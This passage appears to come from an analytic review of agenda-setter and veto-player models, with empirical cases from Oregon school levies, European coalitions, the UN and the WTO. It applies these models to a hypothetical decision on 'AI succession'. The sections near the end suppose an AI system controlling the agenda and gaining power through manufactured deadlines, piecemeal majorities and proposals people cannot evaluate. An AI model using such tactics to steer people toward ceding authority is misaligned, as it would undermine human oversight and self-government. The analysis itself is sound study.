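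Another way to locate the fallback is to infer it from the theory. Koenig and Finke (2007) do this for the treaties of the European Union, which member states can change only by unanimous agreement. They assume that the Treaty of Nice was in the core of the 15 member states at the time, because rational negotiators would have settled on a point there. This is reasonable for a treaty that the same parties negotiated, but it wouldn't work for a fallback that nobody had negotiated.

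A second criticism is that parties make deals across issues. The coalition party at 20 might agree to spend 50 on housing in return for the defence policy it wanted. Tsebelis allows for some of this in his models, because a party can accept a loss on one issue for a gain on another in the same package. But he assumes that all the parties give the issues equal weight, and he leaves out side payments, such as an extra ministry or a promise of support on a future bill. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, notes that without these assumptions the theory would yield almost no general predictions about the effect of adding veto players. Even many veto players could agree easily if each cared about a different issue.

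Tsebelis accepts that parties make deals involving side payments, but argues that including them would make almost any outcome acceptable and systematic analysis impossible. That is a good reason to start with a model that leaves them out, but it doesn't show that they are rare. An empty winset therefore shows only that the parties can't agree on the policy's merits, and someone with enough to offer may still get a change through.

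Parties may also reject changes that they mildly prefer to the fallback. An opposition party may worry that helping the government pass a bill will cost it votes at the next election. Ganghof represents this with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance from its ideal point that a party will accept, divided by the distance from that point to the fallback. In Tsebelis's theory the ratio is one. If it were 0.6 for the party at 20, then with a fallback of 10 the party would accept only amounts from 14 to 26, and a setter at 80 would get 26 instead of 30, which is closer to what the party wants. This refinement may not always be necessary. According to Ganghof and Schulze, Ganghof's later comparison of income tax reforms in seven countries found that the simpler model explained them just as well as one that included electoral motives.

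The most serious criticism may be that researchers often assume what veto players want instead of measuring it. Ganghof argues that someone who is free to choose both the players and their preferences can explain almost any outcome. His example is Giuliano Bonoli's study of pension reform, in which Britain's government made significant concessions even though it was supposedly a single veto player. Bonoli explained the concessions by splitting the government into several players. Ganghof suggests that ministers may simply have changed their minds about what the reform would cost.

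In his test of the theory on labour laws, in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis tries to measure preferences, mainly by using experts' ratings of where parties stand between left and right. Ganghof objects that such ratings capture parties' general aims better than their views on a particular bill. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, even left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand made large cuts, although they did not generally favour lower taxes for the rich. Ganghof thinks they had changed their beliefs about what high rates would achieve. Parties with very different aims could then agree on the same tax cut, and a core drawn from their left-right positions would make agreement look much harder than it was.

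Later researchers have responded with more precise measures, for example by comparing parties' manifestos with the text of bills. But Ganghof and Schulze argue that better measurement also makes the theory less informative. They imagine a central bank whose five board members must all agree on an interest rate. A researcher who asked each member which rates they would accept, between their discussion and the vote, could predict the result perfectly but would still not know why the members wanted those rates.

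## Evidence from budgets, legislation and international bodies

### School levies in Oregon

When the law sets the fallback, researchers know what it is. Oregon's formula gave school districts very different fallback budgets, many of them too low to run the schools. Portland's was so high that the school board usually spent what the law allowed without holding a vote.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, used this variation to test the setter model on 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated how much a typical household in each district would want to spend, based on its income, its share of the tax bill and its number of schoolchildren, and checked whether the fallback explained any of the remaining differences. Boards asked for about 14% more per student, or roughly $130 on an average proposal of $957, when the fallback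 was just too low to keep the schools open than when it was just high enough. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 25%.

Voters' beliefs about school funding also seem to have mattered. Districts received an average of $229 per student in state aid whether or not the levy passed, but the spending figures are consistent with voters not knowing about this aid. Such voters would approve as much local tax as if the schools had no other income, and the aid would be added to it. Ladha and colleagues estimate that this raised proposed spending by about 30%. Voters unaware of the aid would also think the fallback was worse than it was, which would strengthen the board's threat.

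These findings are inferred from budgets, since nobody asked the voters what they knew. The researchers also had to estimate the closure threshold from the same data, and got $211 per student. That seems too little for a school that normally spends $957, but it is more plausible as the local money a school needed on top of state aid. If so, voters may have judged the danger of closure correctly even though they overlooked the aid in other respects.

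A setter who knew exactly what voters would accept would win every vote narrowly. The typical yes share on the first vote was about 53%, but 42 of the 111 boards lost. Asking for $50 too much per student lowered the yes share by an estimated 8.9 percentage points, from 53.5% to 44.6%. Of the boards that lost, 16 resubmitted the same budget, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2%. All 42 eventually won, four of them on the fourth attempt.

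One possible reason is that a defeat makes school closure look more likely, which brings more parents out to vote. Ladha and colleagues point to a Michigan district that Daniel Rubinfeld surveyed in the 1970s. Voters there rejected a budget, then passed an identical one when more women with school-age children turned out.

The Oregon districts that held no vote spent, as a group, over 99% of their fallback (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1987, *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*). The setter model implies this when the fallback lies between the median voter's ideal point and the board's.

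Romer and colleagues later studied 544 districts in New York State in 1975–76, where the fallback was milder. If voters rejected a budget, the schools stayed open on a "contingency" budget, though they might lose extras such as sports matches against other schools. Voters turned down the first proposal in 142 districts, and 60 districts ended up on the contingency budget. In large districts the yes share was close to 50%, as expected if boards were asking for all they could get. Small districts tended to pass their budgets by overwhelming margins.

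That could mean that boards in small districts were less ambitious, or that their voters agreed more with one another. Romer and colleagues couldn't measure the fallback in districts that passed a budget, and they concluded that the difference came mainly from greater disagreement among voters in large districts. The New York votes are therefore weaker evidence than Oregon's that boards always want to spend more.

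### The 1987 safety net

Oregon districts with a low fallback may have differed from the rest in unmeasured ways, but a change in the law allowed a better test. Schools in the state had closed nine times since 1976 because voters refused to fund them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987). In May 1987 Oregonians approved a "safety net" by 56% to 44% (Ballotpedia, *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*). It let a district whose levy failed keep levying the last amount its voters had approved.

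Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, used this change to re-examine the model. From 1987 to 1990, a safety net kept the fallback at or above the previous year's nominal spending. They found that it sharply limited the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

News reports from the time fit this finding. By late September 1987, 37 of the state's 304 districts, with about 65,000 students, were operating under the safety net. In Hillsboro the school year began without buses, and parents complained of blackmail. Two weeks later voters rejected a $2.5 million levy anyway, and the district cut 50 teachers. The law fixed the district's funding if a levy failed, but the board chose which services to cut, so it kept some control over how unpleasant the fallback would be.

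Critics called the new rule a "safety noose" because it guaranteed the previous year's dollar amount while costs kept rising. Mathis (1989) reports in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* that the number of districts relying on it had reached 48 by May 1989. Josephine County's schools had $800,000 less revenue than two years earlier, had laid off 65 employees and had no music, art or physical education teachers.

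In the earlier example, a fallback of zero let the setter get a budget of 80 from a median voter who wanted 40. If a safety net then makes 80 the fallback, no increase can pass, but voters can't cut the budget either. The board can no longer threaten voters with a zero budget, but it keeps the budget it won that way, though inflation reduces its real value. Voters were less willing to guarantee growth. In May 1989 they rejected, by 59% to 41%, an amendment that would have given 100 districts a permanent tax base that could rise by up to 6% a year without a vote (Ballotpedia, *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*).

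Comparing the same districts under two rules controls for many differences between districts, but not for changes over time. The safety net reached the whole state at once, when Oregon's economy was sluggish, and it lasted only a few years. Romer and Rosenthal helped conduct all of these tests of their own model. But *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986, likewise concludes that large districts used low fallbacks and implicit threats of closure to get voters to approve more spending than they wanted.

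### Setters in the laboratory

Researchers can't observe what a school district's median voter wants, but in a laboratory they can assign voters' ideal points. In *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, Eavey and Miller (1984) used experiments to test an idea of the economist William Niskanen, whose work inspired the setter model. Niskanen assumed that an agency with sole control of the agenda could impose its favourite among the outcomes that voters prefer to the status quo. Eavey and Miller found that agenda control let the setter bargain with the voters but not impose that outcome.

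The result agrees with Kormendi and Plott's experiment on control of amendments. The setter formula is therefore best read as an upper limit on the setter's power, at least in small groups. Thousands of separate voters would find it harder than a committee to hold out for a better offer, so Oregon's boards may have come closer to that limit. A negotiation among a few governments would probably be more like the laboratory experiments than the Oregon votes.

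Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between agenda setters would bring the outcome back to what the median voter wants. Eavey (1987) tested this with committees of three in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*. The results suggest that duplicating a bureau's functions isn't enough to do so, although many people assume that bureaus will compete when they can.

### Labour laws and coalition governments

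Tsebelis counted the significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries from 1981 to 1991, using the International Labour Organization's database and an encyclopedia of labour law. Veto-player theory implies that a coalition whose most extreme parties are far apart will pass fewer such laws. Tsebelis also expected more laws from governments that lasted longer and from those that differed more from their predecessors. The data supported all three predictions.

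Tsebelis had only 75 laws to analyse, an average of five per country over the whole period. When he analysed different types of government separately, distance had a statistically significant effect only for minimal winning coalitions, in which every party is needed for a majority. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues tested the theory on a much larger scale in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (2017). They read more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit and recorded about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries over 20 years.

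Across all governments, they found no support for the theory's prediction that distance between the parties reduces reform. In minimal winning coalitions, however, greater distance clearly did reduce reform. The difference makes sense because an oversized coalition can pass a law without one of its parties, so that party may not be able to block it. A minority government needs votes from the opposition, so a party outside the government may have a veto. The evidence suggests that Tsebelis went too far in arguing that all governing parties could be treated as veto players in practice.

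Angelova and colleagues also found more reforms during recessions. Veto-player theory can explain this, because a recession may make existing policy worse for every party and so enlarge the set of changes they would all accept. But the study counts a small change in benefit rules the same as a major reform, while the theory is mainly about large changes. The researchers also had to approximate existing policy by the average position of the governments of the previous four years.

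Other tests have mixed results. Becher (2009), in *Constraining Ministerial Power*, studied labour market reforms in 20 industrial democracies from 1973 to 2000 and found that veto players limited what ministers could change. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study of Irish bills that found only a marginal effect, and a study of 52 international labour conventions that found no support for the theory.

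### When a veto brings change

Some of the clearest examples come from international bodies, where a single government can often block a decision. The member states of the European Union long followed a norm of unanimity in the Council of Ministers. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, introduced qualified majority voting. Tsebelis notes that hundreds of laws followed and the single market was complete within five years. The timing fits the theory, but the governments that gave up their vetoes had also just committed to a single market and might have passed many of these laws anyway.

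A veto preserves the status quo only if the status quo is also what happens when no decision is made. The United Nations Security Council relied on this distinction when it endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. New UN sanctions normally need nine votes out of 15 and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so Russia or China could have blocked them if Iran broke the deal.

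Resolution 2231 removed that protection by changing the fallback. Any country in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which also won only four votes, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

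The vote to continue Iran's sanctions relief fell so far short that the United States, Britain and France didn't need their vetoes. If the Council had instead been voting on whether to impose sanctions, Russia and China could have vetoed them, and Iran would have kept its relief even though nine members opposed it. When the United States tried to trigger the procedure for restoring sanctions in 2020, most of the Council held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the nuclear deal two years earlier. Iran, Russia and China also rejected the 2025 step as invalid. Sanctions have little effect where governments refuse to apply them.

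At the World Trade Organization, refusing consent took enforcement away. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, has seven seats with four-year terms, and three members must hear each case. WTO members fill the seats by consensus, so one objection can block an appointment, and a seat stays empty if its holder's term ends without a successor. The United States, which complained that the body had exceeded its powers, began blocking new appointments in 2017. By December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear a case, and that member's term ended in November 2020. By withholding its consent, the United States achieved much the same result as abolishing the Appellate Body, for which it could never have won a consensus.

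The WTO's founders had been careful about the fallback for the rulings themselves. Under the earlier trade regime, the losing country could block a ruling because adoption required consensus. Since 1995, a ruling has been adopted unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But adoption has to wait for any appeal. With nobody to hear appeals, a losing country can prevent adoption indefinitely by appealing, so the old veto has partly returned.

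| Decision | Agreement needed | Result without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Imposing new UN sanctions | Nine votes and no veto | No sanctions |
| Continuing Iran's relief after notice of a breach | Nine votes and no veto | Sanctions return |
| Adopting a trade ruling before 1995 | Consensus, including the loser | The ruling has no force |
| Rejecting a trade ruling since 1995 | Consensus, including the winner | The ruling takes effect, unless a party appeals |
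| Filling an Appellate Body seat | Consensus | The seat stays empty |

All seven seats on the Appellate Body were empty at the start of 2026, although a group of 130 members had repeatedly proposed filling them. The European Union, China and other members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. The United Kingdom joined them in 2025, but the United States has not joined.

### From many votes to a single decision

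The finding most likely to carry over to a decision on AI succession is that people will accept more from a proposer when the alternative is worse. The size of the effect in Oregon, a gap of about 15% between school budgets, does not indicate how much people would concede to avoid a future they feared.

Oregon's voters regularly voted on school budgets, and the law set the fallback if they rejected one, yet they still seem to have misjudged the schools' finances. Nobody has lived under AI rule, or in a human-led world with AI far more capable than people, so the public could misjudge both much more easily. Whoever persuaded the public that the fallback was bad would gain some of the power that a low levy limit gave a school board.

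The evidence on veto players is harder to apply, because it is strongest where every party's consent is necessary, and no constitution specifies who would have to agree to AI succession. If others could go ahead without it, a government that believed it had a veto might be more like a surplus party in an oversized coalition, whose votes are not needed for a majority.

The Iran and WTO cases are closer to a collective decision on AI succession, since they involve governments with no authority above them. But two cases can't show how often a refusal brings about change. The governments had also agreed in advance on a text that set the fallback, and in Iran's case they still disagreed about whether it had taken effect.

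In nearly all of these examples, people could also respond to a result they disliked. Every Oregon board in the 1971 sample that lost its first vote won a later one, and some WTO members built a substitute for the Appellate Body. Voters and governments might behave differently if they expected no second chance, but none of these studies tested that.

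## Repeated proposals and proposers who know more than the voters

In the one-shot setter model, the proposer makes a single offer and the voters know exactly what it contains. Real proposers often make another proposal after one passes, and they often understand their proposals better than the voters do. A proposer who can keep amending may end up with everything it wants, even if the voters foresee each step. But when voters can't check the proposer's claims, it may struggle to pass even proposals that would benefit them.

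### Taking one share at a time

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who makes a series of proposals before a deadline. A proposal that passes becomes the default that the next one has to beat. Nothing takes effect until the last vote, whereas in other settings a policy can stay in force for years between decisions. The voters foresee what the setter will do in later rounds, and the setter can't make binding promises about those rounds.

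Suppose three districts share a budget of £100 million with the regional office that administers it. The office makes all the proposals, two of the three districts must approve each one, and everyone cares only about their own share. A district with nothing at stake votes yes. The table shows how the money is finally divided, in millions of pounds.

| Rounds of proposals | District A | District B | District C | Regional office |
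|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the initial default) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| One | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With one round, the office takes A's money, and B and C let the proposal pass because they lose nothing. With two rounds, A knows that if the first proposal fails, the office will take A's money in the last round anyway. A and C therefore have nothing to lose by voting for proposals that also take B's money. With three rounds, A and B expect to have nothing left even if they defeat the first proposal, so they accept a series of proposals that takes C's money too.

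This result depends on how voters break ties. Ali and colleagues show that the setter still gets everything as long as each voter breaks the same tie the same way every time. If the districts broke ties in the office's favor only in the last two rounds, the office would never get past 80. Offering A a small bribe in an earlier round wouldn't help, because A would expect a later proposal to take it back.

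The paper also has an example without ties, in which the setter gets an outcome that every voter likes less than the initial default. A setter and three voters rank four policies:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The default is Z. With three rounds, the setter can propose Y, then X, then W, and a majority approves each one, even though the voters look ahead and all three prefer Z to W. If they rejected Y in the first round, the setter would still have two rounds left, enough to move from Z to Y and then to X. In the first vote, they are therefore choosing between ending at W and ending at X, and voters 1 and 3 prefer W.

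### Quotas, vetoes and side payments

When there is a fixed sum to divide, the number of rounds the setter needs depends on how many votes it can do without. If a proposal needs q votes out of n, the setter can take the shares of n − q voters in each round, so it needs n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. In an assembly of 99 members, the setter needs three rounds if the threshold is 66 votes, 11 if it is 90, and 99 if it is 98. A higher threshold slows the setter down but doesn't change the result if there are enough rounds.

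A veto does change the result, because the setter always needs the veto holder's vote. If all three districts had to agree, the office would keep only its original 10. If only C had a veto, the office would take everything from A and B as before and stop at 80, because the veto would protect only C's money.

The result extends beyond budgets to what Ali and colleagues call distribution problems. In these, one player's gain is limited by what others receive, and anyone with something to lose can be made to give some of it to everyone else. Almost any decision becomes a distribution problem once the setter can attach money or favours to its proposals. The ability to offer favours is enough, even if the setter never hands any out.

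On a single scale, by contrast, extra rounds don't help the setter. In the earlier example, the town's median voter wants to spend 40, the setter wants 100, and a fallback of zero leads to spending of 80. The setter can't then use a second round to move from 80 to 90, because the median voter would refuse. But if voters are deciding three or more separate issues together, a setter with enough rounds can almost always get very close to its favourite outcome on all of them. A setter facing opposition on one issue may therefore gain by reopening others, including ones already settled to its liking.

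### Deadlines and revised offers

The setter's power also depends on the deadline. In the example with four policies, a setter who could keep making proposals indefinitely would get only from Z to Y. The voters would reject X because they would expect the setter to follow it with W, which a majority likes less than Y. A deadline solves this problem for the setter because no proposal can follow the last one.

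Ali and colleagues find that, compared with a single round, a setter never does worse with several rounds and a deadline, and never does better with unlimited rounds. The deadline doesn't have to be known from the start. When the players are dividing a fixed sum by majority vote, three rounds' notice is enough. This gives a setter a reason to create a deadline, for example by declaring a crisis or tying a proposal to something urgent, such as raising the government debt limit.

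Few real setters do as well as the regional office. One likely reason is that voters can stick together, as the members of Kormendi and Plott's committees could. If B and C could bind themselves to reject any proposal that cost either of them money, the office would get no further than 50. Ali and colleagues leave open how much such voting blocs would weaken the setter. They cite research showing that congressional committee chairs have disproportionate influence. This fits their result, but the chairs' influence could have other explanations.

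Their setter also knows what everyone wants. Evdokimov instead gives voters private information about their preferences, and finds that the chance to make a new offer after a defeat can help or harm the setter. With a single offer, the setter can ask for a lot and risk being left with the fallback. With revisions, it can usually get something even from reluctant voters, but it may have to settle for less from eager ones, which leaves it worse off if the voters are probably eager.

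### Proposals that voters can't see

A setter may also know more than the voters about its proposal. *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia 1992) models a referendum in which voters know the status quo but not the content of the alternative. If the town's voters can't tell a budget of 80 from one of 100, they will vote the same way on both, so the setter might as well ask for 100. Whether the proposal passes then depends on what voters expect it to contain. A status quo far from what they want is likely to lose, whatever the alternative is.

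Voters can still learn from clues, such as how much a proposer spends. In California in 1988, sponsors spent an average of $755,000 to get a successful initiative onto the November ballot. Someone who pays that much presumably expects a large change, so voters who are fairly content with the status quo can safely vote no. In Lupia's laboratory elections, the option that a fully informed majority would have preferred won 55% of the time when voters had no such clue, 86% when the setter had to pay to make a proposal, and 92.5% when everyone was fully informed.

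Endorsements help voters too. Lupia also surveyed Californians who had just voted on several insurance measures. Those who couldn't answer questions about the measures but knew which groups supported them voted much like similar people who knew the details. In the model, voters who know what the setter wants make no mistakes, because they can work out what it must be proposing.

### The cherry-picking trap

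Knowing what the proposer wants is less useful when voters don't know which options the proposer had. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, study a proposer who privately sees a set of workable policies and puts one forward. A responder then approves it or keeps the status quo. The responder may have the expertise to judge the proposal, or may know only that the proposer chose it.

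In their main example, a policy with the value x is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, and the status quo is worth zero to both. The values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so high values are rare. About 86% of policies have a value below 2, which means that both sides gain. A responder who knew that someone had picked a policy at random would approve it without examining it.

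But the proposer picks its favourite policy, not a random one. The highest of K values averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 1.83 for three policies and 2.08 for four. A responder who can never judge proposals should therefore approve if the proposer has up to three policies to choose from, and refuse if it has four or more. With eight policies, the proposer's favourite would leave the responder 0.72 worse off on average.

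Now suppose there are eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder can judge the proposal. If the responder always approved proposals it couldn't judge, the proposer would "cherry-pick" a harmful policy whenever that policy was worth at least a third more to it than the best policy that helped both sides. The responder would lose on average, so it would do better to refuse. But if it always refused proposals it couldn't judge, a harmful proposal could never pass. The proposer would then offer policies that helped both sides whenever it could, and the responder would do better to approve them.

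In the only equilibrium, a responder who can't judge the proposal approves it about 17% of the time. At that rate, the proposer picks a harmful policy only if the proposer values it roughly three times as much as the best harmless one. About 84% of proposals would benefit both sides, yet only about 34% pass. Of those 34 percentage points, 21 come from responders who can judge the proposal (a quarter of 84%) and 13 from responders who can't (three-quarters of 17%).

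Refusing this often can be rational even though most proposals are good. The good ones tend to leave the responder with little, because they are the proposer's favourites among the policies that help both sides, and the harmful ones can do great harm. On average the gains and losses balance, so the responder does equally well by refusing. As the number of policies grows, the proposer offers something beneficial to both sides almost every time, but the approval rate in this example falls towards 25%, the share of responders who can judge for themselves.

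Ali and colleagues illustrate the trap with the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. President Woodrow Wilson had negotiated the treaty without consulting the Senate, and critics suspected that its collective security clause was meant to move power from Congress to the president. Senators also objected to the treaty's substance, so the case shows that such suspicions occur but not how much they mattered.

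### Ways out of the trap

The trap also hurts the proposer, which would gain from giving up some of its freedom. The table shows each side's average payoff with eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder can judge.

| How the proposal is chosen | Proposer | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| The proposer is bound to offer only policies that help both sides | 1.47 | 0.53 |
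| Someone draws a policy at random | 0.90 | 1.03 |

A binding commitment is best for the proposer, but the responder has to be able to trust it. Even committing to a random draw raises the proposer's payoff by about 55%, because responders who can't judge the policy then approve it every time. This works only because the average policy is good for the responder. The responder could also commit to refusing more of the proposals it can't judge, which would make harmful ones less tempting to propose.

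Another remedy is to make the proposer offer a choice, as bodies that nominate judges often have to do. But with eight policies, a menu of two lowers the approval rate from about 34% to about 25%. The proposer can include one acceptable option for a responder who can judge the policies and one harmful option for a responder who can't, so a responder who can't judge them does better to refuse both. In this example, when there are many policies, a menu must include more than about 37% of them to restore trust.

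Both sides gain when the responder is better informed, up to a point. The proposer behaves no better at first, but more of its proposals pass. In the example, both sides keep gaining until the responder can judge about two proposals in three. Beyond that, more scrutiny still helps the responder but leaves the proposer worse off.

Making the proposer more capable can leave both the proposer and the responder worse off. In a version of the model where the proposer searches for policies over time, Ali and colleagues give a case in which doubling the proposer's speed cuts its payoff by 44% and the responder's by 35%. A faster proposer can more easily wait for a policy that mainly benefits itself, so the responder trusts it less.

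### What persuasion adds

The proposer in the cherry-picking model can't offer evidence. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) lets the proposer offer evidence to a responder who sees the proposal clearly but doesn't know its own preferences. The paper's leading example is an interest group that drafts a bill and also lobbies a legislator to support it.

Suppose current policy is at 0 and the group wants 100. The legislator's ideal point depends on facts that nobody knows yet, and is equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to 100. Its average is 0, so without more information the legislator will reject any increase.

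The group can now commission a study. Its best choice is a study that reports only whether the legislator's ideal point is above about −33. There is a two-in-three chance that it is, in which case the legislator's expected ideal point rises to 33 and the legislator will accept anything up to 67. The study therefore gives the group a two-in-three chance of getting 67, when it previously had no chance of getting anything. The legislator is no better off on average than if policy had stayed at 0, even though the study was accurate. A study that revealed the exact ideal point would be worse for the group.

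Kim and colleagues find that persuasion adds most to the proposer's power when the two sides seem far apart, which is when agenda control alone helps least. If the legislator was already sure to want some increase, the group would do best to provide no information. The result also requires the group to commit to a study in advance and report the findings truthfully. If it learned the facts in private and then told the legislator, the legislator would have no reason to believe it, because the group wants a higher policy whatever the facts are.

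### If the proposer is an AI developer or an AI system

None of these models is about AI, so applying them to AI succession is an inference. Suppose an AI developer, or an AI system itself, controlled which proposals for succession came to a vote. If the only question were how much authority to transfer, a series of votes would gain the proposer no more than a single vote would. If a proposal could also include shares of the wealth that AI produces, or exemptions for particular countries, the decision would resemble the division of the regional budget. The proposer could win a majority at each step by taking from those whose votes it didn't need, and a government with a veto could protect itself without protecting anyone else. The proposer would also gain from convincing people that they had to decide by a certain date.

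The cherry-picking trap works against the proposer. If an AI system were much more capable than people, it could probably find many more workable arrangements than they could, and they might be unable to judge the one it recommended. They would then have good reason to refuse most of its proposals, including many that would benefit them. Greater capability might therefore make people trust the system less, even if its intentions stayed the same. If the fallback were a human-led world, this distrust would help keep humans in charge, but both sides would miss out on some arrangements that would have been better for them.

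The remedies would be harder to apply. A promise to propose only what benefits humanity would do little good if nobody could tell whether the system was keeping it. Endorsements from experts would help only if the experts understood the proposal and the public had reason to trust them. The developer could offer test results, but if it also chose the tests, even accurate results might mainly help get its proposal approved. A random draw would help only if the typical form of AI rule were good for people, which is part of what the voters would be deciding.

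## Decisions that become the next fallback, and decisions that cannot be undone

Under Oregon's safety net of 1987, each school levy that voters approved became the fallback for the next vote. This arrangement is called an endogenous status quo, and *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining* (Eraslan, Evdokimov and Zapal, 2022) surveys the many models of it. Most laws work this way because they stay in force until replaced. More than half of the US federal budget, including Social Security and Medicare, continues from year to year without a new vote. Britain still adjusts public spending in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland with the Barnett formula, which it introduced as a temporary measure in 1978.

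People who vote on such a policy have to consider both how much they like it now and how it will affect their position in the next vote. These considerations can conflict.

Baron (1996), in *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs*, modelled a legislature that votes on the same programme every session, where the fallback is the last version enacted. Spending may rise or fall at first, but it eventually settles at the median legislator's ideal point. Zapal (2016) proved a similar result for three players, however patient they are and however often each gets to propose.

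Proposers in these models moderate their demands to limit what later proposers can do. Suppose again that a town's median voter wants to spend 40, the fallback is zero, and this year's setter wants 100. Next year's setter wants to spend nothing. If this year's setter gets 80, the median voter will accept a cut to zero next year, because zero is no further from 40 than 80 is. If this year's setter asks for only 60, next year's setter can cut spending only to 20, and if this year's setter asks for 40, next year's setter can't change it at all.

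Suppose each setter's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance from their ideal point, so that doubling the distance quadruples the dissatisfaction. The setter who wants 100 then does best by proposing 40. That setter's total dissatisfaction over the two years is 7,200, compared with 8,000 for a proposal of 60 and 10,400 for one of 80. If dissatisfaction were proportional to distance, the three proposals would be equally good. A setter who expects to lose control of the agenda may therefore use much less of their power than the one-vote model implies.

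### Refusing a change that both sides want

During a recession, both conservatives and liberals may want the government to spend more. But if both must agree to any change, conservatives may refuse, fearing that liberals will block a return to lower spending when the economy recovers. Liberals may likewise refuse to cut spending in a boom, fearing that conservatives will block an increase in the next recession. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo*, show that this fear can make parties disagree far more often than their current preferences alone would.

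An earlier version with the same title, Dziuda and Loeper (2011), works through an example with two parties, liberals and conservatives, and two policies, here called high and low spending. In each period a party receives some amount θ if spending is high and −θ if it is low, so it prefers high spending whenever θ is positive. On average θ is 1 for the liberals and 0.01 for the conservatives. Economic shocks move both parties' θ up or down together, with a standard deviation of 1. The parties value the next period 95% as much as the current one, and spending changes only if both vote for the change.

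In equilibrium the parties disagree 77% of the time, compared with 34% if each voted for the policy it currently prefers. The conservatives vote for high spending only if their θ is above about 0.8, although they prefer it whenever θ is positive. The liberals keep voting for high spending until their θ falls below about −1.25, well below the point where they start to prefer low spending.

On average, the conservatives slightly favour high spending. They sometimes vote against it even when they favour it, because the fallback matters only when the parties disagree, and the conservatives always want low spending then. Each party therefore protects the fallback it will want during a disagreement, which may not be the policy it usually prefers.

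This behaviour reinforces itself. When one party becomes more reluctant to move, disagreements become more common and the fallback lasts longer. This gives the other party more reason to care which policy is the fallback, so it becomes more reluctant too. Patience strengthens the effect because patient parties put more weight on future disagreements. In a variant where the conservatives' average θ is −0.1, both parties' reluctance grows without limit as they become perfectly patient, and policy stops responding to the economy.

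This gridlock occurs because each party responds to the other's growing reluctance. Patience alone wouldn't cause it, because if the other party's behaviour stayed fixed, even a perfectly patient party would give up only a limited amount today to protect its fallback. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper show that gridlock can happen even between parties with almost the same preferences, if they are patient enough.

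Veto-player theory therefore probably understates how much adding veto players protects the status quo. A new veto player can block changes it dislikes today, and it also gives everyone else more reason to defend the current fallback. Under simple majority rule on a single scale, this added reason disappears in this model because one pivotal voter can always change the policy back. Dziuda and Loeper (2010), a still earlier draft, includes cases in which each party would rather let the other decide alone than keep its own veto.

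If the law fixed the fallback in advance, each vote would affect only the current period, and the parties could vote for what they currently want. This is an argument for expiry clauses, which stop a policy from automatically becoming the next fallback. The model has only two policies and leaves out side payments, so it may exaggerate gridlock where one party can pay for the other's consent.

### Giving up ground now to gain more later

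A setter may also hold back because it expects to get more later. Buisseret and Bernhardt's *Dynamics of Policymaking* (a 2016 manuscript of a paper published in 2017) studies a setter that proposes a policy before an election, knowing that the election may replace the setter, the veto player or both. The policy adopted before the election is the fallback after it.

Suppose the government spends nothing on childcare, and any change needs the consent of a coalition partner who wants to spend 20. After the election, a new partner who wants 50 will hold the veto, and a setter who wants 100 will make the proposal. The second decision will last four times as long as the first, so it counts four times as much. The table shows the total dissatisfaction, again using squared distances, of two possible pre-election setters.

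| Spending before the election | Spending after the election | Dissatisfaction of a setter who wants 100 | Dissatisfaction of a setter who wants 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 20 | 80 | 8,000 | 26,000 |
| 40 | 60 | 10,000 | 16,000 |

The first partner would accept up to 40. A setter who wants to spend 100 on childcare does best to propose only 20 at first, because the lower fallback will make the second partner willing to accept 80. A setter who opposes childcare spending does best to start with 40, twice as much, because the higher fallback will make the second partner less eager for change.

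Buisseret and Bernhardt find that setters hold back when the future setter and veto player are likely to want change in the same direction. This can happen even if both will be hostile to the current setter. A large reform would leave the two future players further from what they want, so the future veto player would accept a larger reversal. If the future setter and veto player are likely to block each other, the current setter should get as large a reform as possible now, because whatever passes will probably stay in place.

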